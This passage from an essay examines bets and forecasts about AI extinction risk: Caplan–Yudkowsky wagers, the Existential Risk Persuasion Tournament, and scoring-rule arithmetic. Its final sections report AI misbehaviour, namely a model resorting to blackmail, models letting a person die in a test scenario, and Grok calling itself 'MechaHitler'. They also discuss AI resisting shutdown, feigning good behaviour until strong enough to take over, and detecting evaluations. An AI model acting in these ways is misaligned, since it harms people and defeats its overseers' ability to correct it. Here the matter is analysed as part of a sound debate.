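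In 2026 Colbourn also made a bet with Caplan, using the same surface-of-the-Earth test Yudkowsky had accepted. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Caplan wrote that despite Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples", nobody else had tried to make this bet with him. But Colbourn had said two years earlier that he was trying, without success, to interest Caplan in one.

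All three bets double the money, but over very different periods. The last column of the table assumes that money could otherwise earn 5% a year above inflation.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if the world survives | Length | Implied real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% |
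| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | just under 4 years | about 20% | about 40% |

Colbourn's bets therefore look like much stronger evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's. Caplan was delighted with the new terms, which would double his money in under four years. He said believers should be just as pleased, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%. Ignoring interest, the bet is then fair, because he receives €10,000 and has an even chance of owing €20,000. At a real interest rate of 5%, he comes out about €2,000 ahead on average. But Colbourn expected a much higher return, because he held cryptocurrency and start-up shares that he thought would more than double in value by 2028 if humanity survived. Anyone who can double their money in that time should take Grilo's €10,000 whatever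 they believe about AI, so Colbourn's acceptance may reflect his confidence in cryptocurrency as much as his fear of extinction.

Another of Colbourn's agreements uses a broader test of catastrophe. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, the forum user bruce (2025) describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided more than a billion people were alive on each date. The implied real interest rate is again about 20%. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would cancel this debt, but would not cancel a debt under Caplan's terms.

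Yudkowsky had made a different kind of bet long before any of these. A commenter on Caplan's announcement reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a non-aligned superintelligence and the world survived it. Leaving interest aside, the commenter gains on average if the chance of both happening is more than 1%. Yudkowsky would not owe anything just because AI progress was slow, so this bet comes closer to the real disagreement, which is whether such an AI would be deadly. But it has no deadline, so it may never be settled.

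### Why not borrow from a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends, and asked what made the 2017 bet different. He answered that two prominent intellectuals were going on record where people would notice, and that without the public debate the bet was just a loan.

This objection is more serious than it first appears, because a cheaper loan would be better for Yudkowsky than the bet whether his credence in doom is 1% or 99%. If he can borrow $100 from a bank until 2030 at 3% above inflation, he will owe the bank $147, compared with the $200 he would owe Caplan under the bet. If AI kills everyone before then, he repays nothing in either case. The break-even formula doesn't account for the loan because it compares taking the bet with doing nothing.

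Much the same is true of Caplan. If he would otherwise have spent his $100, he has to consider the chance that he will never get it back. But if he would have saved it, extinction would make his savings worthless too, so he only has to compare the bet's interest rate with the rate on his savings. That is why he could treat the bet as a forecast of interest rates and hardly think about extinction.

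Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet given his own beliefs. Colbourn could instead have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. In his view, the market for such a bet is the market for personal loans. Daniel Kokotajlo had reached a similar conclusion about his own position in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He wrote that money is valuable to him only until the "point of no return", after which nobody can prevent catastrophe. He would therefore be better off with a low-interest loan than a bet, however good the odds and however early the payment.

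Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at a constant 15%, he would owe about €16,700 when Grilo's €20,000 fell due, and Grilo's figure also rises with inflation. So Stein-Perlman seems to be right about the price. But a lender who holds cryptocurrency as security can sell it when prices fall, while Grilo accepted an informal promise. Most loans also require regular payments, whereas Colbourn owes Grilo nothing until the end. These are ordinary commercial advantages, but they do help a borrower who expects the world to end first.

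### Money that has to be there at the end

Colbourn can gain from having €10,000 early only if he remains free to spend the money he will need for repayment. If he instead sets aside enough on the first day to repay Grilo in full, he has to lock away about €16,700, assuming a return of 5% above inflation. He would then have received €10,000 but lost the use of €16,700, so PauseAI would have done better if he had donated the €16,700 instead. If AI then kills everyone, that money will go unspent.

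Yudkowsky raised this objection with Colbourn, according to a commenter who agreed that there was "no obvious financial gain" in locking up the repayment. Another commenter argued that a person's consumption matters, not their bank balance. On that view, a prepaid bet helps only believers who would otherwise run out of money before the world ends, because extra money is no use to someone who will die with savings unspent.

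Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he thought humanity had about an even chance of lasting more than five years. He also expected PauseAI to benefit far more from €10,000 right away than from €20,000 in 2028, and he would gladly repay the money if it helped to prevent a catastrophe. But this is an argument for donating right away, which he could have done without a bet if he had the cash. The bet helped him donate only if he couldn't, or didn't want to, sell his investments.

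Someone with a good salary and no savings could give away the whole €10,000 now and start saving for the repayment in the final year. This person would really benefit from the bet if the world ended early. But Grilo would be taking a larger risk, since the repayment would depend on the person keeping their job.

Yudkowsky made a related argument about financial markets in reply to the essay by Chow and colleagues. A trader who foresees an event can usually profit because other traders eventually see it too and the price moves. If AI kills everyone suddenly, the other traders don't realize their mistake in time for the trader to profit. A prepaid bet avoids this problem by paying the pessimist first, but it leaves the pessimist with a debt, which creates all the difficulties about setting money aside.

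### Whether the loser will pay

Caplan loses his money if Yudkowsky defaults, just as he would if the world ended. If d is the chance that a surviving Yudkowsky fails to pay, the chance of repayment is (1 − p)(1 − d). If the money could earn 5% elsewhere, Caplan needs that chance to be above 94%. A 7% risk that both men forget about the bet, or that Yudkowsky can't or won't pay, would therefore make it a poor investment even if AI were safe. One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether anyone would remember to settle in 2030. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how strongly he believed in doom.

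Grilo did this calculation explicitly. He could earn 5% on shares, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised money, and he expected to receive 90%. Extinction risk accounts for almost none of the missing 10%, because he put it at one in ten million a year, which is less than one in two million over the whole bet. For Grilo, the bet was almost entirely a judgment about Colbourn's honesty and finances.

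Sincere belief in doom makes default more tempting. A commenter told Colbourn that if he thought the world was almost certainly doomed, he should spend everything on preventing it and worry about his reputation in the unlikely event of survival, but by the same logic nobody should lend to him. Colbourn put the chance of doom at "maybe 60%" and said he would honour the debt even at 90%, because careless short-term behaviour had created the danger. Grilo trusted him partly because his motives were altruistic.

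Strangers would need better security, which Colbourn found hard to provide. He was willing to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on the house would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent would have to hold money that he preferred to keep in cryptocurrency. An automated contract on a blockchain would require far more collateral than the bet was worth, in case prices crashed. His agreement with bruce avoids the word "bet" and is written as a conditional gift, using a legal template that others can copy, though even bruce warns that this doesn't guarantee enforcement.

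### Betting to be noticed

Colbourn openly wanted publicity. He called signalling his "major motivation" and hoped the bet would get at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. Several commenters supported him, arguing that nobody would have written about a bank loan. Colbourn would have preferred to bet against someone hostile to AI safety, since a bet with a fellow effective altruist is a less striking demonstration.

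A critic in the same discussion thought it slightly harmful to accept a losing bet for publicity and present it as an honest statement of belief. If people do this regularly, readers can no longer infer anyone's beliefs from the odds. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, which may be true given his hopes for his investments. But he would probably have accepted worse terms to get the attention, and outsiders can't tell how much worse.

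In Yudkowsky's case the sum was too small to prove much. Another of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of betting a trivial fraction of one's income to show what one believes about the gravest matter of the day. Yudkowsky was also risking his reputation, but he had protected it considerably by already saying publicly that he wanted to lose and that the bet might not reflect a firm opinion.

### Should believers be deep in debt?

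Caplan ended his 2026 announcement with the jibe that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. He thought that anyone who took such pessimism seriously obviously would. This raises the question of why people who object that a bank loan is better than a prepaid bet haven't taken out a loan.

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe have borrowed on that expectation, on a small scale. Kokotajlo has said this is why his family hadn't paid off its student loans, and why he financed his car over as long a period as possible when he could have paid cash. He would take a large low-interest loan if offered one, but he hadn't done the research to find one. Colbourn had already borrowed against his cryptocurrency. Larger loans are harder to get, because few lenders will make a large unsecured loan and wait 15 years for repayment.

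It also takes a very high credence to justify reckless spending. Suppose you have a fixed sum to spend over two equal periods, and you give probability p to AI killing everyone between them. Assume that each doubling of your spending in a period is worth the same to you, and ignore interest. The best share to spend in the first period is then 1/(2 − p). That is 50% if p is zero, only 53% if p is 10%, 67% if p is 50%, and 91% if p is 90%.

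Someone who gives doom a 10% chance would therefore live almost like everybody else, without borrowing heavily. Caplan's jibe has some force against people who are nearly certain the world will end within a few years. But even they may prefer to spend their money on preventing it, as Colbourn does, and to keep enough for their children in case they are wrong, so their failure to borrow is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say.

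### What survival until 2030 would teach

If humans are still alive on 1 January 2030, an observer could use bits of credit to compare Caplan with a believer in doom, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did for the Mathematical Olympiad. Caplan gave survival a probability of almost 1. The table shows how much credit he would earn relative to people with various credences in doom by that date.

| Believer's credence in doom by 2030 | Probability the believer gave to survival | Credit to Caplan if humanity survives |
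|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 3.3 bits |

An observer who had trusted Caplan and the 50% believer equally should now trust Caplan twice as much as the believer. Against the 10% believer, the ratio is only 1.11 to 1, which moves the observer from 50–50 to about 53–47. Caplan would have to win between six and seven such independent bets to gain one bit of evidence over the 10% believer.

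Evan Hubinger, whose post Shendruk quotes, would lose even less, because his credence of over 10% covers the years to 2036. With a credence of 10% spread evenly over those years, he would lose about 0.05 bits if humanity survived until 2030. He would lose less if he thought most of the danger lay in the 2030s. A win for Caplan would be very weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast, although newspapers might well report it as a defeat for everyone who had warned about AI.

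Nobody can calculate how much credit Yudkowsky would lose, because he never gave a probability of doom by 2030, and his figure of over 95% has no deadline. The terms of the bet don't imply a probability for 2030 either, since the break-even probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50% and he may have accepted for fun.

Colbourn did give a number, 50%, so his bet with Grilo will be more informative. He loses one bit if people are alive in January 2028. The loss from his bet with Caplan can't be counted separately, because surviving until 2030 includes surviving until 2028. If his credence in doom by 2030 was 60%, for example, he would lose a total of 1.3 bits if people survived to that date, including the one bit from 2028.

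Suppose Yudkowsky had put the probability of doom at 50% and Caplan had put it at 0.1%. The end of the world would have earned Yudkowsky 9 bits and survival would have lost him 1, so by his own estimate he could have expected a large gain, about 4 bits. But he could earn the 9 bits only if nobody were left to award them, so anyone who looks up the result of the bet will find that Caplan won.

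## Whether accuracy on short questions supports claims about extinction

Nobody can ever be credited for correctly predicting the end of the world, so p(doom) estimates have to get their credibility from forecasts of other things, as premise 5 says they can. The best test of this so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the same people forecast both human extinction and many smaller events that would resolve within a few years.

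### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy on questions about events up to two years ahead, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

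The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* with the AI figures that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
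| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. The format may partly explain this. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details. Their teammates appeared mostly as anonymous usernames, in a team of about a dozen. Another participant wondered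 whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute later studied a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

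The medians may also not represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another commenter cited a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had checked.

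### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Four concerned AI's performance on tests, and in all four cases AI did better than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

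| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The method that Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their Olympiad bet gives a rough idea of how much this difference should count. If each row were a separate yes-or-no forecast, the experts would earn between one and two bits of credit per row and about six bits in total, and an observer who had trusted the groups equally would then trust the experts about 65 times as much. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who was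 wrong about that would get every row wrong, so the four rows together may be worth little more as evidence than one.

The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI tests, but they were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts had expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did.

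Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

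This is a problem for premise 5. A rule that always predicts no change had a better record than most of the experts and superforecasters, and it also predicts that humans won't go extinct. We wouldn't take its record as evidence about extinction, because it would make the same prediction however dangerous AI was. A human forecaster's record deserves more weight only if the skill behind it also applies to forecasting extinction.

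The institute looked for signs of this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. A simpler explanation for the result is that people who disagree about extinction may give the same answers to the short questions, and so get the same scores. The participants most and least worried about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting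 Research Institute's announcement.

So the study doesn't count against a high p(doom) or a low one. But it means that worried experts can't say the better forecasters agree with them, and sceptics can no longer assume that the superforecasters' record makes 0.38% the more reliable figure. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if the estimates deserved any weight, the superforecasters' should get more than the experts', because past research had found that experts forecast less well, but the two groups did equally well in this tournament.

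Another commenter on the announcement said that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford, all of whom had done very well in Scott Alexander's contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters belonged to overlapping communities.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. Others cover employment in rich countries and software's share of the US economy. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight.

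### Why a good record may not carry over

Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why we can't use any forecasting record to decide whom to believe about extinction. First, extinction by AI is too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start expecting aliens, because predicting elections is a different skill. Second, extinction is rare, if it is possible at all, and scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. Third, long-term forecasts take too long to resolve, though Narayanan and Kapoor think grading forecasters on how well they predict one another might overcome this barrier.

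Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument about rare events with a calculation about two imaginary forecasters, who can be called Fay and Gus. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fay always reports the true probability. Gus does too, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million (10⁸) questions with the log score, or a trillion (10¹²) with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that Fay had the better average. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

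Let e be Gus's minimum, 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below e, which happens on one question in a hundred. On such a question, Fay's expected advantage is (e − p)² under the Brier score and approximately

p ln(p/e) + e − p

under the log score. Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which they agree, her advantage is e³/3 under the Brier score and about e²/4 under the log score. These are tiny numbers, 0.00000033 and 0.000025.

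Luck is much larger. The variance of the score on a single question is about 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.25 under the log score. (Narayanan and Kapoor use 0.1 for both.) For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, Fay's average advantage has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages. If V is the variance of one score and A is her average advantage, the number of questions each must answer is

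N = 1.645² × 2V/A².

This gives about 2 trillion questions for the Brier score and 2 billion for the log score. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated only the order of magnitude and left out constants such as the 1/4, so their figure of a hundred million is too low for their own set-up.

But that set-up gives Fay and Gus different questions. Most of the luck comes from this, since Gus may simply happen to get an easier set. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever p is above 1%, and luck on those questions cancels out. All that matters is the variance of the difference between their scores on the same question, which is about e⁴/3 for the Brier score and e²/4 for the log score. Because this already covers both forecasters, it replaces 2V in the formula:

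Brier: N = 1.645² × (e⁴/3)/(e³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/e², or about 81,000.

Log: N = 1.645² × (e²/4)/(e²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/e², or about 108,000.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different questions | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| Same set-up with the constants included | 2 trillion | 2 billion |
| Both forecasters answer the same questions | about 80,000 | about 110,000 |

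These figures are approximate because they assume the average difference follows a bell curve, but the order of magnitude is right. Giving both forecasters the same questions reduces the number needed from trillions or billions to roughly 10⁵ under either rule.

Most of the 10⁵ questions don't help tell Fay and Gus apart, because the two agree on 99% of them. A scorer who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need about a thousand questions.

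A flat 1% is even easier to test. Suppose Gus gives 1% to each of 300 similar, independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, the usual threshold for counting a result against a hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe two forecasters, one who puts the risk from AI at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million, and argue that we couldn't use track records to decide whom to trust. But 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by about 20 to 1.

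It is hard to find 300 comparable cases. A scorer could easily collect 300 rare events, such as a large earthquake in a particular region in a particular week, and find out whether Gus exaggerates the risk of earthquakes. If he does, we might be a little more suspicious of his 1% for AI, but he could reasonably reply that he knows more about AI than about earthquakes. To test the AI experts' median of 3% in the same way, we would need to watch 99 civilisations like ours develop AI and survive to 2100, or 787 to test the superforecasters' 0.38%. We can observe only our own civilisation, and we don't yet know whether it will survive to 2100.

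The obstacle to testing these forecasts is therefore the lack of comparable events, rather than rarity itself. Forecasts of rare events can be tested when there are many similar events, which insurers use to set prices. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can detect exaggeration in p(doom), though they are wrong that exaggeration of small risks is undetectable in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages exaggeration. Because the log score's penalty for a mistaken 0% is unlimited, they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. But under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the average of the range, weighted by how plausible each value is. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The average is about 1%. They acknowledge in a footnote that the average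 is the best report under these rules, but suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. For decisions, the average is the right number. You should expect about ten catastrophes in a thousand such situations, so an insurer who set premiums for a one-in-a-million risk would go bankrupt.

### How accuracy declines over 25 years

Extinction forecasts usually run to 2100, far beyond the range of an ordinary forecasting tournament. There is little evidence about accuracy over such long periods, partly because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found in a review. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if governments stop collecting the statistics it refers to.

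*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses some forecasts from Tetlock's earlier research. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

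The Brier scores got worse with time, partly because more of the events had happened after 25 years than after five, which makes the questions harder. A purer measure of discrimination is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculated this for the same forecasts in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

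| Forecasts | Brier, 5 years | Brier, 25 years | Discrimination, 5 years | Discrimination, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.86 | about 0.75 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the others' at five years, and the gap was wider at 25. The specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of getting nuclear weapons within 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. All three countries went on to test weapons. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and everyone's accuracy fell faster over time than it did on nuclear weapons.

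The political scientist Daniel Treisman has proposed one explanation, that some processes are more regular than others. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders move for many unrelated reasons, so knowing about Sudan helps little in forecasting Ukraine's borders. If this is right, good short-term forecasts make long-term ones more credible, but only on the same subject and only if the causes stay regular. Worried people and sceptics disagree about, among other things, whether AI is more like bomb-building or border changes in this respect.

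The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and every success came from the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. They also required answers in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% one.

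The 1997 group also answered a question closer to p(doom), which was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. Nobody had done so since 1945.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the specialists have better scores for the first two periods. The groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 agree, so that record can't help us choose between them. The record from the 2022 tournament didn't help with the most important question either.

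The specialists' good record also depends on no one having used a nuclear weapon before 2007. If someone had, their average Brier score on those two periods would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't know whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or was a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war. The specialists may deserve their good scores, but with only one history to observe, we can't rule out that they underestimated the danger and were lucky.

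### Forecasting the steps towards catastrophe

A defender of premise 5 can reply that an AI catastrophe would have precursors. Before an AI could kill everyone, companies would have to build very capable systems, people would have to give those systems access to important things, and the systems would have to resist correction. Forecasters can give probabilities for these steps and be scored on them. These steps would supply some of the comparable events that extinction lacks, because companies release many AI models and each can be tested in many ways.

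Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones, provided the milestones are meaningful. They give the counterexample of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which the crowd thought 96% likely. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) likewise complain of "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

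Accurate forecasts of milestones also support only part of a p(doom). Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% combines a 50% chance of AGI this century with a 0.76% chance of extinction if it arrives, and an expert's 3% combines a 90% chance of AGI with a 3.3% chance of extinction if it arrives. If AGI then arrives, the superforecaster should admit to having been further off about that, but their p(doom) only doubles to 0.76%, while the expert's rises to 3.3%. The expert's figure is still more than four times as high because the two forecasters mainly disagree about what AGI would do. The numbers are invented, but anyone who already thinks AGI is at least 50% likely should at most double their p(doom) on learning that it is certain, unless they also change their mind about how dangerous it is.

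Precursors that bear on the danger itself would be more useful. In the institute's group of 22, the sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the worried participants put it at 20%. For a sceptic to move to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe as in worlds that don't. Four independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were as strong as Carol's failed test, which was nearly four times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe. The institute asked the 22 participants to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds as much as possible.

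It is hard to find precursors on which the two sides make different predictions. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried. In a footnote to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano explains that they also looked for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a really surprising prediction. They couldn't find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

In the comments, Yudkowsky listed events he had proposed instead. Besides the doubling of the world economy, they included fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect either of the last two before the problem of controlling AI had become critical. He did expect much more spending on training than he thought Yudkowsky did, and suggested they could bet on lower levels of spending. "I don't think worldviews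 usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined," he wrote.

That is a reasonable standard, and precursors could meet it. But two people who had argued for years about how AI would develop, and who both wanted to bet, agreed on only one modest test, the Olympiad. This suggests that they would make very similar predictions about most of what can be observed in advance. They may also not have looked for long enough, since they were trying to find a bet between two people, not design a set of questions for hundreds.

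In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the lack of such predictions as a fault in the theory presented in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that training produces AI systems with strange preferences that nobody intended, and that these systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuit of those preferences. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is unfalsifiable in practice, though they don't demand an existing murderous superintelligence as proof.

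Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from earlier systems. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of incident, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, models choosing to let a person die in an invented scenario, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human failings, so the list fits a theory of human drives better.

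Both sides in this exchange accept that the incidents happened, and each counts them in its own favour. Neither published a forecast of them beforehand, so readers have to judge after the event what each theory would have predicted. If Yudkowsky and Soares, and Barnett and colleagues, had each published in 2020 their probability that a leading chatbot would attempt blackmail within five years, a scorer could have compared the two forecasts.

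In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. disputes the claim that AI systems' failings are all human. S.K. notes that users found a fascination with spirals in GPT-4o and some Claude models, which is hard to explain as a human motive. S.K. also points out that Grok impersonated Hitler with very little encouragement. Its instructions had told it not to shy away from well-supported claims that were politically incorrect, and few people would respond to that as Grok did. Even if AI systems do have human drives, S.K. is not reassured, because ordinary humans have supported genocide.

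These are fair points about how to read the evidence, but they too were made after the event. A commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay at the Effective Altruism Forum objected instead that it is unreasonable to insist on one kind of evidence and refuse to consider a theoretical argument. That objection is fair, because a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for theirs that a critic can examine. Barnett and colleagues do examine them, arguing for instance that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, because evolution can shape a brain only indirectly through genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network. But if the case for doom rests on theory, its defenders are accountable for their reasons, and good scores on other questions add little support.

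The sharpest disagreement is about what the good behaviour of current AI shows. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people used AI every day and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill anyone. They compared Yudkowsky and Soares to someone who suspects poison when a colleague brings cookies to the office. S.K. replies that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so an AI with that goal would gain nothing by trying. According to the book, the danger comes only after AI becomes strong enough to win.

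Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a line. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in others, so developers can see problems and correct them. They could turn this prediction into questions with dates and probabilities, such as how often systems will try to avoid being shut down and whether that rate will fall from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the same questions.

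A rising rate would favour the book much more than a falling rate would favour its critics, because the book's argument allows for systems that behave well until they are strong enough to stop doing so. If both sides expect good behaviour before that point, observing it shouldn't change anyone's mind, however often it happens. Developers could try to get round this by giving an AI a fake opportunity to take over and watching what it does. S.K. objects that the most advanced systems can probably already tell when they are being tested.

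The sceptics can also keep their theory when its predictions fail. Barnett conceded the bet on seven milestones but still saw a huge gap between passing tests and reshaping the economy. He may have been right, but to show that this wasn't just an excuse, he would have to say in advance which result would count as closing the gap.

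## Holding forecasts to account when no outcome will arrive

If nearby events can't settle who is right about extinction, a scorer needs something else to compare the forecasts with. Which substitute might work depends on why the outcome is missing. A forecast of AI's share of the economy in 2100 will resolve eventually, but too late to help anyone decide what to do now. A forecast of extinction may come true with nobody left to observe it or collect a reward. A conditional forecast has no outcome if its condition never holds. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast, and nobody will find out whether it was right if governments stop everyone from building superintelligence.

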